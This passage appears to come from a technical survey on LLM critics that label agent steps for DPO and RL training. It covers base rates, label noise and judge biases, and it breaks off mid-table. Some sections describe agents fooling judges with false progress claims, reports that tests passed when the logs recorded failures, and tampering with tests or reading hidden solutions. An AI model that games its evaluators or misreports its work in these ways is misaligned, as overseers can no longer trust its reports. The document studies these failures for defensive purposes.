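A critic's precision depends on how common bad steps are. In Fan and colleagues' data, 64.6% of the steps in failed HotpotQA runs were bad, compared with 3.8% of the steps in successful runs on BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark. Suppose a critic catches 80% of bad steps and wrongly fails 10% of good steps. Its "fail" verdicts would be right 94% of the time on the failed HotpotQA runs and 24% on the successful BFCL runs.

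The base rate also affects accuracy. The table shows the step accuracy of three models, all with reasoning turned on, and the estimated step accuracy of a critic that approves every step. The estimate is based on the benchmark's average run lengths and shares of correct steps.

| Tasks | Approving every step | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | about 53% | 75.8% | 72.3% | 70.0% |
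| GAIA | about 38% | 79.7% | 70.9% | 53.1% |
| BFCL | about 77% | 81.8% | 64.9% | 73.2% |
| τ²-bench | about 66% | 83.4% | 75.2% | 71.8% |

On BFCL, a critic that approved everything would score higher than both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B, but it would be useless for building preference pairs. Qwen3-30B averages 68.5% across tasks but does much worse on GAIA than on the others. Gemini 3 Flash had the best average, 81.6%, but it identified the first bad step, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs. The first bad step matters most for a preference pair because a better action there could have changed the run.

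Fan and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B both approved too many steps, and that the problem was worse in Qwen3-30B. Neutral steps were the hardest to recognise, and the models often marked them as correct. In the booking, a critic with this weakness would give the same label to turning to the July page and clicking 19 June, so the two actions would not form a preference pair.

Suppose a developer gives a pass-or-fail critic two actions from the same state and makes a preference pair whenever the critic passes one and fails the other. Both actions are good in 80% of cases, and only one is good in the other 20%. The critic catches 80% of bad actions and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, and its errors on the two actions are independent.

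| Actions | Critic's mistake | Calculation | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | Fails one of them | 0.8 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.144 |
| One good, one bad | None | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.144 |
| One good, one bad | Fails the good one and passes the bad one | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.004 |

The critic turns 29.2% of the candidates into preference pairs, but about half of those pairs (14.4% of the candidates) express no real difference. It is still right on 89% of the individual steps, about the same as the critics that Bu and colleagues audited, but a critic that approved every step would be right on 90%, because only 10% of the steps are bad.

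False fails do more harm than false passes in this example. Halving the false-fail rate to 5% reduces the share of meaningless pairs from 49% to 33%, while raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% reduces it only to 46%. A false pass on a bad action usually prevents a pair from forming, because the critic also passes the good action.

One remedy is to have the critic rejudge each failed step with a different prompt and keep the "fail" only if both verdicts agree. If the second verdict has the same error rates and its errors are independent, the share of meaningless pairs falls to 11%, while the number of correct pairs falls by only about an eighth. Real verdicts are unlikely to be that independent. Mohammadi found that repeated samples from one judge usually missed the same faults, so a different model is a better choice for the second verdict. If the critic fails both actions whenever it misreads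 a page, the share of meaningless pairs before this second check will be smaller than in the table.

### What flipped labels do to DPO

Preference training can tolerate some wrong labels, but they weaken what the policy learns. Let the margin be the score difference in the DPO loss, β times the difference between the two log-probability ratios. Suppose the true margin is 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an accurate judge then prefers the better action σ(2) = 88.1% of the time. If random errors flip 20% of the labels, the better action wins only

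0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 72.8%

of the comparisons. DPO fits the log-odds of the labels it receives, log(0.728/0.272), so the learned margin is about 1, half the true one. With β at 0.5 and a reference model that gives both actions the same probability, the trained policy picks the better action 88% of the time instead of 98%.

This calculation assumes that the policy is trained on many labels for the same choice. Agent data often has only one label per pair, so a flipped label pushes the policy towards the worse action unless labels on similar pairs counteract it.

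Errors that aren't random can reverse the preference a policy learns as well as weaken it. Suppose the critic is wrong on 80% of pairs that involve a calendar, which make up a fifth of the data, and on 5% of the rest. The average error rate is still 20%. With the same true margin of 2, DPO learns a margin of about 1.7 on the other pairs but about −1 on the calendar pairs, where the policy comes to prefer the wrong date. This is the main reason to measure errors by type of task.

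Some versions of the loss allow for label noise. Let m be the margin and ε the share of labels that are flipped. Conservative DPO treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)

With ε at 0.2, the loss on one labelled pair is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and a larger margin raises the loss. This works like the soft labels described for Agent Q, except that the weights come from the critic's error rate instead of the gap in Q. It limits the damage from any one label but doesn't recover the true margin. In the example with a true margin of 2, it would lower the learned margin further, from about 1 to 0.56.

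Robust DPO instead subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

L = [ −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) + ε · log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over many random flips, this loss has its minimum at the true margin of 2. But it gives each individual label more influence. At a margin of 5, its gradient on a pair is still about 50 times as large as that of ordinary DPO, and it never fades to zero. The loss relies on correct and flipped labels for similar choices to balance each other, so conservative DPO is safer when most states have only one label.

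Both losses need a value for ε, which the audit can provide. The critic in the base-rate example reverses the true order in 1.4% of the pairs it produces, but another 49% have an arbitrary order. Counting half of the arbitrary labels as flips gives an ε of about 0.26. One value for the whole dataset won't correct the calendar problem, because an ε of 0.2 is too high for most pairs and much too low for those with calendars. When the critic is wrong more than half the time on some type of step, the developer should remove those pairs or have people label them.

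### Judges of whole attempts

Most published tests of judges for agents measure how accurately a judge decides whether a whole attempt succeeded. A judge can get that right without identifying which step caused the result, so these tests are only indirect evidence of how accurate its step labels are. They do show how much error rates vary and what happens when an agent trains on imperfect verdicts.

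Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on 931 runs by phone agents in 68 Android apps. Two to four people labelled each run as a success or failure, and their labels agreed 88.4% of the time on average. The benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, combines six judging methods with five language models. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best result came from Gemini 3 Flash with the simplest method, a prompt containing the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots.

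Wang and colleagues also examined the runs that at least four of the other five methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such runs, and 30 were successes that it rejected, most often because it relied on the last screenshot and overlooked evidence that the agent had finished the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and 71 were failures that it accepted. In many of these, the agent had completed only part of the task or had ignored a condition such as "nearest".

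These opposite patterns of error depend on the prompt as well as the model. With the simplest method, GPT-5-mini's precision and recall imply that it accepted about 62 failed runs and rejected about 24 successful ones, so most of its errors were also wrongful approvals. A developer who changes a critic's prompt should therefore repeat the audit.

A weak judge can also reach high agreement when most runs fail. Bu and colleagues used a judge of whole attempts that agreed with experts on 90% of runs, but its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was only about 77%. If they computed F1 for successful runs, the two figures imply that between 17% and 27% of the runs succeeded. A judge that rejected every run would then have agreed with the experts on 73% to 83% of them.

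The labels used to check a critic can also be wrong. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents, and experts reviewed each one for success, side effects and repetition. Common benchmarks' scoring rules tended to under-report success. An audit that treated those rules as the truth would count some of a judge's correct passes as false passes.

### Training on imperfect rewards

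Wang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent with each of four reward sources, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. Three sources were language models given the simplest judging prompt, and the fourth was the rule-based checker in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The same checker scored all the trained agents, so the result for the agent trained with it is best read as an upper bound. The table shows each source's agreement with human labels and the success rates of the trained agents.

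| Source of reward | Accuracy | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate rewards generally produced better agents. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate overall, so comparing them helps show the effect of different kinds of error. GPT-5.2's success labels were correct 93.7% of the time, against 80.2% for Qwen's, so Qwen's labels rewarded more failed attempts. At the best checkpoints, the agent trained on Qwen's labels scored 2.7 points lower on the easy tasks and 1.5 points lower on all tasks than the agent trained on GPT-5.2's. This suggests that false passes harm training more than false fails do.

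The evidence for that is weak, and Wang and colleagues call the comparison suggestive. The two agents tied at the final checkpoint. Each gap at the best checkpoint amounts to about five test attempts, out of roughly 183 on the easy tasks and 348 overall. Judging by the computing time they report, they also did only one training run per source of reward and used the three random seeds for testing.

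The finding may not apply to preference pairs. A false pass on a whole attempt directly rewards a failure. But when a developer builds pairs from pass-or-fail verdicts and most candidate actions are good, false fails can do more harm than false passes, as the base-rate example shows.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, try to correct for the judge's mistakes by adjusting the reward. Let f be the false-pass rate, g the false-fail rate and v the verdict, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The corrected reward is

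r = (v − f) / (1 − f − g)

If the critic passes 10% of failed attempts (f = 0.1) and fails 20% of successful ones (g = 0.2), the reward is about 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. Successful attempts then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1, and failed attempts average 0. The formula works only when f + g is less than 1, and it magnifies noise when the sum is close to 1.

Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux. They set aside a third of them to measure the judge's error rates on each system and used the rest for training. The judge saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. When they trained a separate agent for each system, the corrected reward led to success rates of 20.3%, 44.2% and 43.2% on three benchmarks, on average 5.1 points higher than with the uncorrected reward. When they trained one agent for all three systems, the average advantage was only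 1.6 points.

The correction itself does not easily explain this pattern. For an agent trained on one system, the formula multiplies every reward by the same number and subtracts the same constant. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this does not affect such training in expectation, although it can affect stability in practice. Only the agent trained on all three systems receives different corrections for different tasks, yet it gained less. The larger rewards may have acted like a higher learning rate, or the difference may be due to chance, since the results do not show how much training runs vary.

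The correction would also leave preference pairs unchanged, because a corrected pass still scores above a corrected fail, so the same action is still preferred. For pairs, the measured error rates have to be used in the loss or in selecting which pairs to keep. The error rates also have to be measured again as training changes the agent's behaviour.

### Defects that span several turns

Some errors are hard to detect because they show up only when one step is compared with another. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated the test conversations, which contained more complicated situations than ordinary customer traffic would. In one batch, the automated quality gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that human reviewers found. In a larger batch that included the first,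 it flagged none of the 100 conversations, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

These figures describe the gate, which responded only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The gate never used the judge's scores, so the figures don't show how well the judge detected problems. The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or order confirmation, but the scoring rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice, and none of them reached the gate. A developer who reads only a critic's score could miss useful information in the same way.

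However, many of the judge's notes may have been false alarms. The judge suspected a bug in 57% of conversations, but when two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 19% and the other in 11%. They agreed on 90% of conversations, about the same as in Fan and colleagues' study, but κ was only 0.61 because defects were so rare that chance alone would have produced 74% agreement. In seven of their eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect, so the human labels probably understate the number of defects.

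Zhang and colleagues report that the automated judging did best on problems visible in a single reply, such as the wrong language or an invented statistic, and worst on problems that require comparing several turns. For example, the agent added items the customer hadn't ordered, or placed an order without clear confirmation. It sometimes stayed stuck in a handover to staff after the customer had said "never mind". In another case, a customer with dairy in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm the order. The confirmation looks correct to a judge that reads only the last turn.

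Developers can use a judge's error rates to estimate how many defects there really are, with a standard correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The critic in the base-rate example fails 17% of all steps. With a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the formula gives (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), which is the 10% of steps that are bad. When recall is low, a small change in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If a judge with 20% recall flags 10% of conversations, the true share is 50% with no false alarms and 33% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the judge flags nothing, as the gate did in the larger batch, the formula can't recover the true share.

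To test a step critic for this weakness, labellers can record how many earlier steps they had to read to recognise each bad one. The developer can then compute the critic's recall separately for errors visible in a single step and errors that depend on the history. Run length is a rougher guide, because a long run can contain an obvious mistake and a short run can contain one that is recognisable only from the first message.

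## Systematic biases in critic judgements

A critic's mistakes do more harm when they all push the agent in the same direction. Random errors push it towards an action in some preference pairs and away from that action in others, so they partly cancel over many pairs. Errors from a bias add up, and the agent can learn a habit from them.

Suppose a critic labels 1,000 pairs, each comparing two equally good actions, one with short reasoning and one with long reasoning. If the critic picks at random, the gap between the long version's wins and losses is typically about 32. If the critic picks the long version 60% of the time, the gap is 200. With 2,000 pairs, the random gap grows only to about 45, while the biased gap doubles to 400.

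DPO fits the log-odds of the labels, which are log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, when 60% of labels favour the long version. If the reference model gives the long and short versions equal probability and the agent learns the pattern shared across pairs, it will write the long version 69% of the time with β at 0.5 and 98% of the time with β at 0.1. An audit of single steps would find no mistakes, because both actions in every pair are good.

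Asking a critic the same question again doesn't remove its bias, even if its answers are consistent. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, had a judge compare the same videos three times in the same order. The runs agreed on 83% to 87% of pairs, but the results changed dramatically when the order changed.

In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) tested four older chat judges for random variation by repeating the same judgements five times, and for sensitivity to format by rewording the answers without changing their meaning. Their method adds random noise to the scores to limit the influence of a measured bias. This would do little for preference pairs, because a critic that favours long reasoning would still favour it on average after the noise is added.

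Developers therefore need a separate test for each bias they suspect. Most of the evidence is about critics' verdicts rather than the agents trained on them, so the agent habits described for each bias are predictions based on how DPO uses labels.

### The order of the options

A critic with position bias favours an action because of its place in the prompt. The favoured place depends on the model. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared judges on text summaries and found 908 cases in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the two summaries. In 794 of these cases, Haiku chose the second summary in both orders, and in one it chose the first in both. The judge in *MEDit-Bench* tended to favour the first video.

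The direct evidence on agents is more reassuring about order bias. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare coding agents' trajectories in both orders, then averaged the second-placed agent's advantage across the two orders. This average is zero if order has no overall effect. It was never more than 0.04 from zero, while the real difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and the weaker Haiku 4.5 was 0.37 to 0.51. The judge received a separate review of each trajectory before comparing them, which may have reduced the effect of order.

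However, an average position bias near zero can hide many reversals if the judge favours the first answer on some tasks and the second on others. In a text example from *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), swapping the order of two English answers changed a small Qwen judge's verdict on 37% of items, although its success rates in the two orders differed by only 7 percentage points.

The effect of a critic's position bias on the agent depends on how the developer orders the candidates. Random ordering turns the bias into noise, while a fixed order can teach the agent a systematic preference. For example, if a program lists dates in calendar order, a critic that favours the first option teaches the agent to pick early dates. If the program lists the policy's most likely action first, the same critic reinforces whatever the agent already does.

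One can test for position bias by having the critic judge each pair in both orders and counting how often its preference changes. Judging some pairs twice in the same order shows how many of those changes are ordinary variation between runs.

### How many pairs survive an order swap

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3% of the answer pairs it judged. Suppose a developer has a critic judge 1,000 candidate pairs in both orders, which takes 2,000 calls, and keeps only the pairs where the critic picks the same action twice. At that rate of inconsistency, the developer would keep 747 pairs.

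Other judges would leave far fewer. The table shows the same calculation for another rate from that paper and two rates from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026).

| Judge and material | Inconsistent | Pairs left from 1,000 | Calls per surviving pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answers | 25.3% | 747 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, answers | 44.4% | 556 | 3.6 |
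| GPT-5.2, long outputs | 55.6% | 444 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, long outputs | 78.7% | 213 | 9.4 |

GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency rate of 78.7% is higher than the 50% expected from a judge that picked a winner at random each time, so the order within each pair must have decided many of its verdicts. These rates come from text and may not apply to agent steps. A developer can estimate a particular critic's rate from 200 pairs, with a margin of error of about six percentage points if the true rate is near 25%.

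The swap improves the labels but leaves many errors in place. Suppose the critic misreads the page in 100 of the 1,000 pairs and picks the worse action in both orders. In each of the 253 inconsistent pairs, the critic is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a single call per pair in random order would produce about 227 wrong labels, or 23%. After the swap, 100 of the 747 remaining labels would be wrong, or 13%.

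Those 100 errors survive the swap because they depend on the action, not its position in the prompt. A critic can also pick the same action both times when it favours longer reasoning or its own style, believes the agent's account, misses an invented tool or a wrong argument, or follows a hint in its prompt, so the swap cannot reveal these errors either. Keeping only the pairs that survive raises the share of such errors, in this example from 10% of the original pairs to 13% of the surviving ones.

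The swap also removes close comparisons more often than easy ones. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two options are similar in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links inconsistency to the gap between the options and argues that inconsistency is an unreliable measure of a judge's quality. In the booking example, "click 19 June" over "click 12 June" should be kept, but "click 19 June" over "turn to July" is more likely to be discarded. Discarding a pair loses little if the critic could not tell the two options apart anyway, but the agent then trains mostly on obvious mistakes.

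When close comparisons matter, the developer can average the critic's probabilities over both orders and use the result as a soft label. Scoring each action in its own prompt avoids order effects.

### Longer runs and longer reasoning

Critics can also treat length as a sign of quality. Researchers first described this verbosity bias in models that judged chat responses, where the extra length was only text. An agent can also add length by taking more actions.

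*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of judge bias in a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of tool-using trajectories. When a task needed no tools, judges often marked down a direct answer and rewarded unnecessary tool calls, which the paper calls "effort bias". They also tended to reward an agent for retrying after an error, even if it repeated an identical failed call. These findings come from reading examples, so they don't establish how common either bias is. In the category with unnecessary tool calls, the better and worse runs had almost the same average length (1,363 and 1,358 tokens), so the judges were probably responding to the calls rather than the amount of text.

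In the same benchmark, judges were also less accurate on long inputs. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. Judges that compared two runs in one prompt lost the most accuracy, probably because they had to read both. A critic that compares two actions after one shared history has much less to read.

An agent trained by a critic that favours length would learn to take unnecessary steps. In the booking, it might search for the restaurant again and reload the calendar before picking 19 June. The final booking would still be correct, so an outcome reward would not discourage the extra steps.

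KC tests for length bias by appending redundant, repeated steps to a correct trajectory and asking the judge which version is better. In the equivalent test on text, the Qwen judge preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 English judgements and 10 of 40 Hindi ones. To test a step critic, the developer can lengthen the reasoning without adding information or changing the action. The developer can also compare the critic's choices with existing human labels. If people prefer the longer option in half of the pairs and the critic prefers it in two thirds, the critic is probably rewarding length.

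### The critic's own style

A critic may favour actions written by its own model or a related one. Podivilov and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same runs by agents based on those two models. The judges picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge preferred the agent based on its own model, and in 5% each preferred the other agent.

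Half of the net difference came from how pleasant the agent was to work with, the most subjective of the five criteria. On that criterion, each judge favoured its own family in 11 disagreements, and in none did each favour the other's. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average. The experiment can't show which judge was biased, since one neutral judge and one strongly biased judge could produce the same pattern.

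Studies of text disagree about how widespread self-preference bias is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other answer and three had almost no preference. The two studies measured the bias differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

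Some of the preference may also be justified. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites work in which strong judges favoured their own answers to checkable questions mostly because those answers were right. It also cites work that found judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. That would explain why hiding names helps so little, since the wording stays the same.

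Training on such labels would push the agent towards the critic's way of writing, even where the wording has no effect on the task. A bare click on a date has little style to copy, so the bias probably enters mainly through the reasoning. This bias differs from preference leakage, in which the judge favours a model because of that model's training data.

*Counsel* (2026) compares how often judges criticise parts of runs by agents from their own model family and from other families. A lower rate for their own family could mean that those agents made fewer mistakes, so the developer should also have judges from other families assess the same steps. If the critic rates its own family's actions higher than those judges do, but agrees with them about other actions, self-preference is the likely cause.

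### The agent's account of its own work

An agent often describes its progress as it works, and a critic may accept the description without checking it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions or the pages it saw, can lead judges to accept many more failed runs.

Critics do catch some false claims. In AgentLens, the judge had to cite the parts of the run that supported its review. Of 32 reviews of coding runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 7 flagged unreliable checks or reports, including claims that tests had passed when the log recorded failures. However, these reviews don't show how many false claims the judge missed.

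If the critic rewards confident claims, the agent can learn to write "I have selected 19 June" after clicking 12 June. Its description becomes more convincing, but it still picks the wrong date. Agents that learn to exploit the critic this way become harder to supervise.

To test whether the agent's reasoning sways the critic, the developer can have the critic judge the same steps with and without it. If a step passes only with the reasoning, a person should check whether the page supports that reasoning, since it sometimes gives a legitimate explanation. If many of these passes depend on false claims, removing the reasoning from the critic's prompt is safer than telling the critic to be sceptical.

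### Invented tools and wrong arguments

A trajectory can read smoothly even though it contains a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or a call to a real tool with the wrong date. KC uses the term "hallucination blindness" for a judge's failure to notice the first error and "argument blindness" for its failure to notice the second.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence of both. Their benchmark includes 275 pairs about irrelevant or unavailable tools, in which the most common fault in the worse run was an invented tool use. Twelve prompted judges picked the better run in 50% to 76% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the worse runs had other faults, such as needless refusals, so these figures only partly reflect how well the judges detect invented tools.

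The judges also did poorly when the user changed the request partway through. Weak judges often preferred an agent that completed the original plan. For example, a user booking a restaurant table might change the party from four to five after the agent has opened the form. A call to book a table for four then has the wrong party size, even though it matches the user's first message.

Instructions to check every step can help, as they did in Mohammadi's support desk, though the runs there were short and followed one script.

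An agent trained by a critic that misses these errors would learn to produce plausible-looking calls without checking that the tool exists or that the values match the request. Calls to invented tools usually fail at once, so an outcome reward may correct that habit. Wrong arguments are more dangerous because the call can still succeed, for example by booking the wrong table.

BabelJudge tests for these blind spots without human labels. It damages a correct trajectory, so the original is known to be the better of the two. The table lists the nine kinds of damage, with invented examples from the restaurant booking.

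| Damage | Example |
|---|---|
| Change an argument | A party of four becomes a party of five |
| Swap a tool's name for another in the run | The agent calls the search tool to make the booking |
| Insert a made-up tool call | The agent calls a "priority table" tool that doesn't exist |
| Remove a required argument | The booking call has no date |
| Add a meaningless argument | The booking call includes a colour |
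| Remove an intermediate step | The agent never checks which times are free |
| Change a tool's result | The site offered 7 p.m., but the record shows 9 p.m. |
| Stop at the midpoint | The run ends after the party size |
| Append repeated steps | The agent searches for the restaurant again |

The judge compares each damaged run with its original in both orders. BabelJudge computes how often the judge prefers the original overall, how often it does so when an argument is wrong or missing, and how often it rejects the run with an invented tool. BabelJudge can present the runs as bare tool calls or include the agent's thoughts. Comparing the two versions would show whether the thoughts make the judge more likely to miss a wrong argument.

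BabelJudge reports results only for text, with none for agent trajectories. They come from one small judge, a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and only ten reference answers per language. The judge preferred the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict when the two answers were swapped on only 48% of items. BabelJudge is a useful method for testing an agent critic, but its results don't yet show how often such critics miss an invented tool or a wrong argument in a tool call.

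The method has two weaknesses. Removing a step or adding a meaningless argument doesn't always make a run worse, because the step may have been unnecessary and the tool may ignore the argument. The damage also appears to change only the written record, so a changed argument would stay next to the result of the original call. A judge could spot the fault from that mismatch without comparing the argument with the request. Mohammadi avoided the mismatch by rerunning the tools after planting each fault.

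BabelJudge also combines its measurements into one reliability score, which can be misleading. For text, the score penalises a bias towards length only when the judge prefers padded answers more than half the time. As a result, Hindi had the highest reliability score of the four languages, although the judge chose padded answers most often in Hindi. Developers should look at each error rate separately.

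The simplest way to test a step critic on pairs with known answers is to take an action known to be correct, change one of its arguments, and ask the critic to compare the two actions in the same state. A person should check a sample of these pairs, because some of the changed actions may also be acceptable.

### Hints in the critic's prompt

A critic's prompt may contain an earlier verdict, a reviewer's note or a rubric written with a particular mistake in mind. If the critic gives such a hint more weight than the evidence, its verdict will repeat the hint.

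Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied this in four judges that could use tools to investigate a finished task, for example by querying a database or running tests. Each judge assessed about 980 runs from five datasets, which covered databases, files, web research, terminal tasks and software bugs. Existing checkers supplied the correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues first had the judge assess each run three times without a hint and took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with one added sentence, which claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. They counted how many correct verdicts this false hint overturned.

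In one case, an agent had to migrate 200 customer records to a database. Without the hint, the judge checked the records and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With the hint, it ran similar checks and again found all 200 records, but deferred to the expert and failed the run, with a confidence of 0.70 in that verdict.

Across all combinations of judge and dataset, the hint overturned an average of 31% of correct verdicts. Counting every run equally gives 26%, because the hint overturned a smaller share of verdicts on the largest dataset. A much weaker hint, in which someone said they had only skimmed the run, still overturned 11% on average.

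The strong hint overturned 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's, although Opus was slightly more accurate without the hint. Sonnet's low rate depends heavily on the software-bug dataset, where it judged runs produced by the same model and the hint overturned only 10 of its 393 correct verdicts. On the other four datasets, the hint overturned 20%.

Each hint contradicted the judge, so the hints also corrected some wrong verdicts. Sonnet's overall accuracy barely changed because it had 81 corrections and 78 new errors. Opus had 150 corrections and 287 new errors. Overall accuracy can therefore understate how strongly a hint affects a judge.

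The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts somewhat more often in runs where they took more turns, while the two open-weight judges did so less often in longer runs. These correlations are weak, and they don't show that more investigation causes the errors, because the researchers didn't control the number of turns. Difficult runs may require more turns and also make a judge easier to sway. In about 70% of the Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge had already reached the right conclusion before reversing it, so the problem was usually not a lack of evidence.

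The wording of the hint also mattered. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which kinds of error a failed run contained. When a hint asserted that certain errors were present, Sonnet marked 65% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked, compared with 22% when the hint asked it to check for them. Claims attributed to an expert had about twice the effect of claims attributed to an earlier language-model judge. A developer who wants the critic to look for a known problem should therefore ask it to check for the problem rather than assert that it is there.

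False hints of failure usually overturned more correct verdicts than false hints of success did. On the database tasks, they overturned 61% of correct verdicts, compared with 34% for false hints of success. The pattern reversed only on the software-bug dataset. When preference pairs are built from pass-or-fail verdicts, a false fail can produce a pair in which both actions are good.

The habits an agent learns depend on the hints given to the critic. Suppose an agent takes five sound steps towards a booking, then picks the wrong date. If the critic's prompt includes the fact that the booking failed, the critic may reject the five sound steps too. Its labels then repeat the outcome reward, including the errors that step labels should correct. If a rubric includes a warning that agents often pick the wrong date, the critic may reject correct dates and teach the agent to hesitate whenever it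 has to choose one.

A developer can test whether a critic defers to hints by having it judge the same steps without a hint, with a false hint of success and with a false hint of failure. The share of correct verdicts that change when a hint is added measures this deference. Including steps that the critic judged wrongly without a hint also shows whether a hint ever helps.

Brown and colleagues tried several remedies on Sonnet. The most effective was a one-line instruction to treat earlier reviews as unreliable and reach an independent conclusion. With this instruction, the hint overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%. The researchers wrote the instruction with this kind of hint in mind, so it may work less well against others. When a critic labels training data, the developer controls the prompt and can usually leave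 earlier verdicts out.

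## Leakage between the critic, the agent and the reward

A hint in the critic's prompt is one case of a wider problem, in which information about the reward reaches a part of training that should not have it. Some researchers call this reward leakage, but the term has no settled meaning. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses it for an agent's access to hidden solutions and for tampering with the tests. *One to More, More to One* (2026) calls the first problem solution leakage and the second verifier exploitation. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), leakage means that privileged information, which only the training process should have, influences what the policy learns to write.

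Critic labels can go wrong through at least four routes that go by the name of leakage. In the restaurant booking, they could look like this:

- The critic learns that the booking failed and rejects the party size, which was right.
- One model proposes "click 19 June" and then scores its own proposal against the agent's action.
- An error message after a failed attempt contains the expected date, and the agent copies it into the next attempt.
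- The critic overlooks wrong dates when it labels the training pairs, and overlooks them again when it tests the trained agent.

Preventing one kind of leakage does not prevent the others. For example, hiding the test files from the agent does not keep the result from the critic.

### When the critic knows the result

Knowing the result can help a critic place blame. If it knows that the site booked 12 June instead of 19 June, it has a reason to look for the step that set the date. But knowing the result may also lead it to blame a reasonable step. Suppose the agent correctly picks 19 June, but another customer takes the last table before the agent confirms. A critic that knows the booking failed may still blame the choice of date. If picking 19 June leads to a booking 80% of the time, the critic sees this misleading result in one run in five. A critic that judges the step by the result is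 in effect using a Monte Carlo label from a single rollout.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) deliberately let the critic in *CriticSearch* see the result of each attempt. The agents answer questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. After each attempt, the critic, a frozen language model, reads the question, the whole attempt and the correct answer, then labels every search Good or Bad. A search is Good if it contributes to the final answer or returns partly useful information, and Bad if it is redundant, goes in the wrong direction or is too unclear to return correct information.

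A Good search scores 1 and a Bad one 0, and the method divides each score by the number of Good searches in the attempt. It then mixes this share with the outcome:

credit = 0.25 · (critic's share) + 0.75 · (outcome advantage)

The outcome advantage is the attempt's reward minus the average over five attempts at the same question, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a failed attempt has an advantage of −1 and contains two Good searches and one Bad one. Each Good search gets 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.625, and the Bad one gets −0.75. A search wrongly labelled Bad therefore loses only a small bonus. In a preference pair, the same mistake could make a sound action the rejected one, so errors from hindsight would do more damage.

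The table shows the share of questions that a 7-billion-parameter agent answered correctly after three kinds of training.

| Training | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 41.8% | 40.0% | 18.7% | 40.8% | 35.3% |
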